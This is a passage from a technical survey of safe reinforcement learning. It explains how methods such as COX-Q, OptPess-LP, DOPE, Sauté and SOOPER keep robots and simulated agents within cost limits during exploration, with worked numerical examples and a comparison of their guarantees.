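The result for PointButton1 also depended on the settings. ORAC's worst-half cost was 9.6 with the chosen degree of optimism about cost, 14.3 with half as much and 10.3 with one and a half times as much. Making the reward estimate more or less optimistic also raised the worst-half cost above 10. Each alternative setting had only four runs, but the results suggest that ORAC's margin under the limit depended partly on tuning.

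The clearest improvement came in CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use. The agent earns reward by drawing less electricity from the grid and incurs a cost when the indoor temperature strays from its target. Rare power cuts force it to rely on solar panels and a battery, so a careful agent keeps some charge in reserve. Over a simulated month of 720 steps, the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes had to stay within 720. ORAC and Worst-Case SAC both met this limit, with tail costs of 703 and 700. ORAC had a higher reward (−1,299 against −1,418) and broke the temperature limit in fewer of the steps during power cuts (65% against 70%). A version of SAC that limits only mean cost had a higher reward of −606, but its mean cost of 773 was over the limit.

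All these figures come from separate evaluation episodes. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for a safe policy at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration. They suggest future work on switching between optimism and caution.

### COX-Q's rule for choosing a direction

Li and colleagues designed Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning (COX-Q) to limit the cost of exploring. It combines truncated quantile critics with an exploration policy that, like OAC's, shifts the average action. Before each step, COX-Q sets the direction of the shift and then its length.

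If the mean cost estimate at the current state and average action is at or below the limit $d$, COX-Q follows the gradient of the high reward estimate, $g_r$, and ignores cost. If the estimate is above $d$, COX-Q starts from the combined direction $g_r - \lambda g_c$, where $g_c$ is the gradient of a low estimate of tail cost. The paper's pseudo-code keeps the cost term even when the estimate is at or below $d$, which makes little difference when $\lambda$ is close to zero.

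The combined direction can still raise the cost if reward dominates, or lower the reward if cost dominates. COX-Q checks for both problems and makes the smallest change that removes them. Suppose an action has a driving force and a steering angle with equal spread. The reward estimate rises fastest in the direction $(2, 1)$ and the cost estimate in the direction $(2, -1)$, so driving harder raises both, while steering left raises reward and lowers cost.

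| $\lambda$ | Combined direction | Problem | Direction used |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $(1,\ 1.5)$ | cost would rise | $(0.8,\ 1.6)$ |
| 1 | $(0,\ 2)$ | none | $(0,\ 2)$ |
| 2 | $(-2,\ 3)$ | reward would fall | $(-1.6,\ 3.2)$ |

In the first row, the inner product of the combined direction with the cost gradient is $1\times2 - 1.5\times1 = 0.5$. It is positive, so the shift would raise the estimated cost. COX-Q subtracts the part that points along the cost gradient:

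$$(1,\,1.5) - \frac{0.5}{5}\,(2,\,-1) = (0.8,\;1.6),$$

where 5 is the squared length of the cost gradient. The robot now drives a little less hard and steers further to the left. Its estimated cost stays level and its estimated reward still rises. When the actions have unequal spreads, the inner products include the covariance $\Sigma$.

The rule protects reward as well as safety. With $\lambda = 2$, the robot is over its cost limit, and a step in the combined direction would lower the estimated cost but also lose some reward. The correction prevents this loss, but a step of the same size then lowers the estimated cost by about 8% less than it would without the correction.

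Other researchers address the same conflict when updating the learned policy. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for cases near the limit where a change to the policy's weights would raise both reward and cost. SGPC, by Liu and colleagues, guides the actor's updates towards actions it predicts are safe, and its test costs mostly settled below the limit with smaller oscillations. Both methods make the target policy safer, but an agent that shifts its actions away from that policy also needs to control the cost of the shift.

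### How far the robot may go

COX-Q limits the length of the shift to what the remaining cost allowance permits. It calculates the slope, which is how fast the mean cost estimate $\bar Q_C$ rises per unit of step in the chosen direction. If the slope is positive and the estimate is within the limit, the step length is

$$\eta^* = \min\Big(\eta,\; \frac{d-\bar Q_C}{\text{slope}}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the longest step that the limit on divergence allows. With an estimated cost of 8, a limit of 10 and a slope of 4, the robot has an allowance of 2 and can take a step of at most $2/4 = 0.5$. If the slope were 1, the cap would be 2, and the limit on divergence would probably apply first.

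When the estimated cost falls in the chosen direction, COX-Q takes the full step. When the estimated cost rises and the robot is already over the limit, COX-Q does not shift the action. The robot still moves, using the target policy with its usual randomness, so a step of zero prevents only the additional cost of optimistic exploration.

The final part of the rule uses measured costs. Near the best action the gradients are close to zero and their signs keep changing, so the shift can jump back and forth and add nothing but noise. COX-Q therefore reduces the maximum step when the recent measured cost is above the limit and increases it again when the cost is below. (The printed formula has the opposite effect, which is probably a sign error.)

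Measuring costs can also expose a problem that a cap on single actions doesn't account for. The cap is calculated as if the robot returns to the target policy after one shifted action, but the exploration policy shifts every action. If each shift raises the cost value by only 0.02, the exploration policy's discounted cost is higher than the target policy's by $0.02/(1-0.99) = 2$, which is most of the usual limit of 2.5.

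### Results with speed limits and hazards

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on four running tasks and five navigation tasks, with ten training runs each. On the running tasks, COX-Q's training cost stayed close to or below the limit, particularly in the middle and late stages, and its test cost quickly fell almost to zero. Each of the other off-policy algorithms had higher training costs on at least one task. The Humanoid results provide little evidence about safety, because none of the other methods taught it to move fast enough to break the speed limit.

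On the navigation tasks, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy algorithms. Its advantage was clearest on the two button tasks with the Car robot and on the box-pushing task. Its training and test costs both ended below the limit of 10, but only after early violations. The on-policy methods also met the limit, but earned much less reward.

To find out what the exploration rule contributed, Li and colleagues trained two other versions with the same quantile critics, one with no added exploration and one that explored the way ORAC does. Both earned more reward than the competing algorithms, so most of the gain in reward came from the critics.

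On the running tasks, both exploration rules increased the training cost compared with no added exploration, but only COX-Q's rule kept it within the limit. If training cost were the only concern, it would therefore be better to leave out optimistic exploration.

On the navigation tasks, the exploration rule made little difference because reward and cost rarely conflicted. On the box-pushing task, they conflicted less than 2% of the time early in training. Li and colleagues suggest that because rewards and costs are rare, most gradients are close to zero and their directions are largely random. The robot also started over its cost limit, which made COX-Q's steps very short, so the rule could do little to help in the period with the most violations.

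### Learning to drive in traffic

Reward and cost conflicted much more often in the driving experiments. A simulated car had to overtake a slow vehicle, cross an intersection without traffic lights, or turn at a T-junction. It earned reward for distance travelled and a bonus for arriving. Colliding, leaving the road, or driving on the wrong side each had a cost of 10 and ended the episode.

Li and colleagues first gave collisions a higher cost than less serious events, but the car learned to drive off the road to avoid collisions. They therefore gave every unsafe event the same cost.

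The cost limit was only 0.01, so the agent exceeded it throughout training and COX-Q nearly always had to balance reward against cost. Li and colleagues switched off the adjustment based on recent cost because it would have reduced exploration to zero. These runs therefore test COX-Q's choice of direction and its rule for single steps, but not this adjustment.

The table compares COX-Q with CAL and with a version of ORAC that used COX-Q's critics. Training events are collisions and road departures over 512,000 steps, excluding a short initial period. The last three columns give the number of collisions in 2,000 test drives.

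| Scenario | Training: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q | Test: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

COX-Q had about half as many training events as ORAC in two scenarios and less than a third as many at the intersection. It also had similar or fewer test collisions, and far fewer drives that ran out of time. Both algorithms used the same type of critic, so the exploration rule probably explains the differences.

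CAL, which adds no optimistic exploration, had fewer training events than COX-Q in all three scenarios, by 7% or 8% in two of them and 52% at the intersection. COX-Q had fewer test collisions in all three, but its critics also differed from CAL's, and Li and colleagues reported no driving test of COX-Q's critics without the added exploration. It is therefore unclear whether the extra accidents in training made the final policy safer.

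Even if they did, the exchange may not be worthwhile outside a simulator. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events in training, then 10 fewer collisions and road departures combined in 2,000 test drives. At that rate, the car would need about 77,000 drives to make up for the extra accidents in training. For overtaking, where the gap in test results was much larger, it would need about 2,700.

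These calculations are rough because each agent had only one training run, and another random seed could change the ranking of CAL and COX-Q. The test results at the intersection are uncertain even for these trained policies, since the difference between 23 and 12 collisions is less than two standard errors. ORAC had many more training events in every scenario, which is harder to attribute to chance.

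### When the allowance is wrong

COX-Q's cap works only if the cost estimate is accurate. In the example with an estimate of 8, a limit of 10 and a slope of 4, suppose the true cost is 9.5. The robot then has an allowance of only 0.5 and should take a step of at most 0.125. Instead, it takes a step of 0.5, which raises its true cost to 11.5. An error in the slope has a similar effect. If the estimate of 8 is right but the true slope is 8, the same step raises the cost to 12.

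Such errors are most likely early in training, when a new critic's near-zero estimates make most states appear safe and COX-Q follows reward alone. The estimated slope is also close to zero. With a cost limit of 2.5, a cost estimate of zero and a slope of 0.01, the cap on step length is 250, far more than the divergence limit allows. The robot therefore takes the longest permitted steps towards reward when it has the least information about hazards. The adjustment based on measured cost can shorten these steps, but only after the robot has incurred the cost.

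Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q does not effectively control the cost of data collection while its critics are unreliable. They suggest combining it with a learned model of the environment, or with reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which the robot can still avoid danger. In their later paper on COP-Q, they argue that safe and efficient control depends critically on reliable estimates of both reward and cost.

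An agent can at least avoid estimating the cost it has already incurred. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) give the policy a running total of the episode's cost along with its state, so that it can behave more carefully once the total is close to the limit. If the limit is 25 steps in hazards, a robot that has spent 20 can then take into account that 5 remain. It still needs a critic to predict whether its next route will use them.

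## What guarantees of safe learning require

Most of the methods described so far react to a danger only after the agent has encountered it. Some researchers aim to prove that an agent stays within its limit from the first episode to the last. For a statistical reason, their proofs all rely on something the agent knows before training.

### Why data alone is not enough

Suppose a robot has the same unknown probability of failing on each trip. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing $n$ trips without a failure is $0.999^n$, which drops to 5% at $n = 2{,}995$. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trips without a failure. If the robot fails once, the required total rises to about 4,700 trips.

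A robot that fails once in 1,000 trips would fail three times on average during this 3,000-trip test. The result applies only to the policy that drove those trips. A run of 10 million steps with batches of 30,000 steps changes the policy about 330 times. Testing each version separately would take about a million trips, a hundred times as many episodes as the run contains.

Average cost is easier to check. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, about 270 episodes are enough to show that a policy with a mean of 20 is under a limit of 25. But the robot has to run the policy to collect those episodes, and it runs its first policy before it has any data. An agent that must never exceed its limit therefore needs a safe policy to start with. It also needs assumptions about its environment that let it use data from one policy to assess the next.

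### Tightening the limit by what the agent does not know

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) deliberately overestimate costs by an amount they prove is sufficient. Their OptPess-LP algorithm applies to environments with finite sets of states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$, $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and a cost between 0 and 1 per step. The agent knows a safe policy $\pi_0$ and its expected cost $d_0$, which is below the limit $d$.

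The agent counts its visits $N$ to each combination of state, action and time step, and computes a radius

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}, \qquad Z = \log\frac{16\,|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|HK}{\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true cost and transition probability stays within this radius of its estimate throughout training. The environments that fit within the radius form a confidence set. Each episode then goes as follows:

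1. The agent updates its estimates and raises each estimated cost by $(1+H|\mathcal{S}|)\,\beta$. The larger part of this margin covers errors about where an action leads.
2. It computes the cost of $\pi_0$ using the raised estimates. If the result is at least halfway from $d_0$ to $d$, it runs $\pi_0$ again.
3. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose raised cost is at most $d$, and runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

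The confidence margin depends on how often the robot has tried something, whereas CAL's margin depends on whether its critics' estimates differ. After 50 harmless trips on the narrow route, all the critics estimate a cost near zero. But at 95% confidence, 50 harmless trips are compatible with an accident risk of up to 5.8%, or an expected cost of 2.9 per trip. This estimate is too cautious, since the true cost is 0.5, but it accounts for the danger. The confidence margin adds the most cost where the robot has hardly been, while MICE, by Gao and colleagues, adds cost where accidents have happened.

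The margin also protects against the optimizer's curse. With high probability, the raised cost estimates are simultaneously at least as high as the true costs for every policy the agent may choose. When this holds, the agent cannot select a policy whose raised estimate is below its true cost, even by choosing the one that looks best.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most $d$. They also limit the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always running the best safe policy. For large $K$, it grows as

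$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\!\left(\frac{H^3}{d-d_0}\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|^3|\mathcal{A}|K}\right),$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}$ hides constants and logarithms. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

This guarantee requires a huge margin. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10-step episodes, 100 million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin after 100 visits to the same state and action at the same time step is 57 per step, although the cost of a step is at most 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 32 million such visits.

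### What zero violation permits

To learn about other routes, an agent must sometimes depart from its safe policy $\pi_0$. It can do so when that policy's cost is below the limit. Suppose the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, and the agent is confident that $\pi_0$ averages at most 20. Even if an untried route could have as many as 1,000 unsafe steps, the agent can take it in up to $(25-20)/(1000-20) \approx 0.5\%$ of episodes and keep the average within 25.

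"Zero violation" therefore means that no policy exceeds the limit on average. The robot could still be unsafe on every step of the one episode in 200 that tries the new route.

A safe policy $\pi_0$ that is close to the limit leaves the agent little room to explore. When the gap $d-d_0$ is below 1, the bound on how long the agent has to repeat $\pi_0$ grows with $1/(d-d_0)^2$, so halving the gap quadruples the bound.

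Liu and colleagues did not test OptPess-LP. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented it in *DOPE* and found that the agent ran its safe policy for so long that it was slow to learn anything better. Their own algorithm, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration (DOPE), keeps the raised costs and the bonus for uncertain rewards, but also chooses the policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities in the confidence set. This could make a dangerous policy look safe, but the costs are raised enough to cover the error. DOPE has the same kind of safety guarantee as OptPess-LP, and its regret bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$.

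The experiments used two very small environments. One has three states in a circle. In the other, a device streams media and chooses between a fast and a slow connection at each of ten steps. It tries to keep its buffer from running empty while using the fast connection at most five times on average. The buffer holds up to 20 packets, so there are 21 states. The safe starting policies came from solving each task with a limit a fifth as high. Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the limit, and DOPE lost much less reward. An algorithm without raised costs learned fastest on the streaming task but violated the limit substantially. Less cautious starting policies reduced DOPE's losses slightly.

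### When no safe policy is available

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for an agent that knows some policy has a cost of $d_0$ but doesn't know which one. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and adds a safety margin to the estimated cost of each episode $k$, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. They prove that the total constraint violation stays below a constant, however long training lasts.

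This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because safe episodes offset unsafe ones in the total, as they do in the cost rate. The constant can also be very large. In the example with 10 states and a gap of 1, the margin takes about 80 billion episodes to shrink to half the gap, and the proof allows violations throughout that time. The algorithm may well do better in practice, but the theorem guarantees little about safety in the early episodes.

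### A penalty that rises before the limit

Confidence sets require a model of the environment. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, analyse a model-free alternative, which adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward. With a single cost limit, the agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi) + \eta\,\log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big).$$

The second term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. Its derivative gives cost an effective weight of $\eta/(d-J_C)$. With $\eta = 1$, this weight is 0.5 when the cost is 2 below the limit, 2 at 0.5 below, and 10 at 0.1 below. An ordinary multiplier starts to rise only after a violation.

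Before each update, the agent collects fresh episodes and estimates the cost, the reward and their gradients. It then cautiously estimates how far it is from the cost limit and keeps the step small enough to stay within that distance. The agent doesn't use a critic, so it avoids bootstrapping and the bias that comes from a critic's underestimates.

The theorem states that, with high probability, every policy meets the limit and the last one is close to optimal. It assumes:

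- a starting policy that is safely below the limit;
- a way to move back from the limit whenever the agent gets close to it;
- a policy that stays random enough to keep exploring;
- a policy network flexible enough to come close to the best policy.

Safety makes learning slower. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the agent needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples, compared with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for a similar method that meets the limit only on average over training. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes a million times as much data instead of 10,000 times. The agent uses much of this data to estimate gradients near the limit, where halving the distance to the limit raises the number of episodes needed sixteenfold. The barrier also keeps the final policy a little below the limit. If a multiplier of 2 would hold the cost at the limit, then $\eta = 1$ holds it 0.5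 below, a gap of about five unsafe steps per episode.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method only in a gridworld. Two other algorithms also stayed safe there, but only after the researchers tuned the algorithms' step sizes by hand. On a real robot, that tuning could cause constraint violations.

### Putting the remaining allowance into the state

All of these theorems limit expected cost. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, want every single episode to stay within the limit. Like Moghimi and Ávila Pires, they let the policy see how much of the episode's cost allowance is left. This allowance, $z$, becomes part of the state:

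$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

In the experiments, $\gamma$ is 1 for costs, so $z$ counts down from the limit. Once $z$ drops below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty $n$ on every step instead of its usual reward. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, to which any standard algorithm can be applied.

With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected loss must stay within the limit with probability one ("almost surely"). Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value under a finite penalty of $n$ per step approaches the infinite-penalty value as $n$ grows. In practice, the agent uses a finite penalty, so the best policy can still break the limit. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 more reward but has a 0.1% chance of using up the allowance with 20 steps to go. With $n = 200$, the expected penalty is $0.001 \times 20 \times 200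 = 4$, which is less than the extra reward, so the best policy takes the shortcut and breaks its limit in one of every thousand episodes on average.

Raising $n$ does not reliably reduce violations. On a double-pendulum task, increasing $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to more, probably because such large values destabilise training. The "almost surely safe" guarantee therefore applies only to the exact solution of an idealised problem. The learned policy is an approximation that depends on a critic, and a critic that overestimates reward can mask the penalty. In Safety Gym, a few episodes still went over the limit. Even where none did, 500 test episodes could only show that violations are rarer than about 1 in 170.

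The remaining allowance is still useful. Without it, the double-pendulum agent stayed far below its limit and did its task much worse. Agents trained with an allowance of 60 also coped with allowances of 40 or 80, apart from some outliers.

### Raising the limit gradually

Sauté does not address violations during training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) address these in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* with Simmer, which starts with a stricter limit and relaxes it step by step. In Safety Gym, they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Two other versions adjust the limit during training, one with a proportional-integral controller and the other by using Q-learning to learn when to raise or lower it.

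On a pendulum task where every episode had to meet the limit, both versions of Simmer led to fewer violating episodes than a fixed limit did. In Safety Gym, adding Simmer to the PID Lagrangian method generally lowered the cost rate over training, with similar reward. Learning took more data because the agent in effect learns a series of policies for different limits.

Simmer's margin resembles the shrinking one in OptPess-PrimalDual, but Simmer sets it from a schedule or recent costs rather than from the agent's uncertainty. Sootla and colleagues offer no guarantee. They report an initial burst of violations that a stricter starting limit reduces but does not prevent, and they see no way to avoid it without further assumptions about the environment.

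### Correcting one action at a time

An action filter leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes unsafe actions just before the robot carries them out. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use a continuous safety signal $y$, such as closeness to a hazard, which must stay below $y_{\max}$. From recorded data, a network learns how strongly each part of the action affects the signal in a given state. With $g$ for these effects, the predicted next value is $y + g^{\top}a$, and the filter replaces the action $a$ with

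$$a - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{y + g^{\top}a - y_{\max}}{g^{\top}g}\right) g.$$

This is the smallest change that brings the prediction down to the limit. Suppose $y = 0.8$, $y_{\max} = 1$ and $g = (0.5, -0.1)$, and the policy proposes a driving force of 0.6 and a steering angle of 0.2. The predicted signal is 1.08. The filter reduces the force to about 0.45 and increases the steering angle to about 0.23, which lowers the prediction to 1.

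The calculation takes a few multiplications, so it adds almost no computing time. Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible network that could predict the signal from any combination of state and action. It also corrected unsafe actions, but the agent had to search for each correction step by step and could settle on a poor one.

Conservative Safety Critics also screen actions, using an estimate of long-run risk. The linear filter accounts for only the next step. If the robot is already moving too fast to stop, correcting the next action can't help, so the designer has to choose a signal and a limit that leave enough room to brake. The filter also relies on the recorded data. If the true effect of driving force is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the corrected action still takes the signal to about 1.09.

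### Falling back on a safe policy

Recent model-based methods extend confidence sets to robots with continuous states. The agent learns to predict how its environment responds to actions and how uncertain each prediction is. In *ActSafe* (2024), the agent first explores where its model is most uncertain, using only policies that remain safe under pessimistic predictions. *ActSafe* proves an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains along any of these policies, and the bound shrinks with more episodes. Because the agent ignores reward during this phase, it may do its task badly until the phase ends.

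Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine the two phases in an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts from a cautious policy, the prior, which comes from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds up

$$\Phi = \text{cost so far} + \gamma^t\, Q_C^{\text{prior}}(s_t,a_t),$$

where the last term is a pessimistic cost value for taking the proposed action and then following the prior. If $\Phi$ is below the limit, the robot takes the action; otherwise the prior takes over. Suppose the limit is 2.5, the discounted cost so far is 0.6 and 100 steps have passed, so that $\gamma^t = 0.37$. If driving through a gap has a pessimistic cost value of 4, $\Phi$ is 2.1 and the robot goes ahead. If the value is 6, $\Phi$ is 2.8 and the prior takes over.

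The method is pessimistic because it adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of every predicted step. The agent trains its policy in the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of what the prior would earn from that point as its reward. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior whenever it can safely earn more on its own. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which helps improve the model.

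Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the limit and the average loss of reward shrinks towards zero. The proof makes demanding assumptions: the environment responds smoothly, within known bounds, the model's uncertainty covers its real errors, and the prior's expected cost from every state is no higher than the best safe policy's. The theorem also requires a large weight on uncertainty. For a robot with 46 sensor readings and $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is at least 770 before further factors for noise and confidence.

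With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot could go 368 steps without any cost, then spend the rest of the episode inside hazards and still meet its discounted limit. Excluding the penalty for uncertainty, no cost value can exceed 100, and after 368 steps discounting means that even a value of 100 adds less than 2.5 to $\Phi$.

The experiments used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the model that the theorem assumes. In five simulated tasks, the environment behaved differently from the simulator that had produced the prior. SOOPER kept its undiscounted costs within the limit throughout training on all five, and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so. It also safely improved on a prior for PointGoal1 trained from 2 million recorded steps, though collecting such data beforehand may involve accidents.

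The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while choosing actions 60 times a second. In five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit during training and ended with about twice the prior's reward. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, but five runs are too few to show how reliable it is. Even with no violations in five runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

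### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Needs in advance | What the limit applies to | Tested on | Guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, DOPE | safe policy; finite states | average cost of each policy | up to 21 states | yes, with high probability |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | cost of some safe policy | total violation over training | theory only | bounded total |
| Log barrier | safe starting policy | average cost of each policy | gridworld | yes, with high probability |
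| Sauté | penalty size | cost of each episode | Safety Gym | none |
| Simmer | limits to try | average or each episode | Safety Gym | none |
| Linear action filter | recorded data; safety signal | next step | continuous control | only if predictions are accurate |
| SOOPER | safe prior; reliable uncertainty | average cost of each policy | real race car | yes, under its assumptions |

The methods that guarantee safety throughout training all need a safe policy to start from, and checking that it is safe takes data. A simulator can supply thousands of harmless trials, but the results apply to the real system only as far as the simulator matches it. SOOPER's theorem therefore requires a known bound on the mismatch. If the bound is smaller than the actual mismatch, the starting policy may be unsafe from the first episode.

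The phrase "with high probability" also applies to a whole training run. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to one run in twenty may break the limit, and the theorems do not bound how far those runs exceed it.
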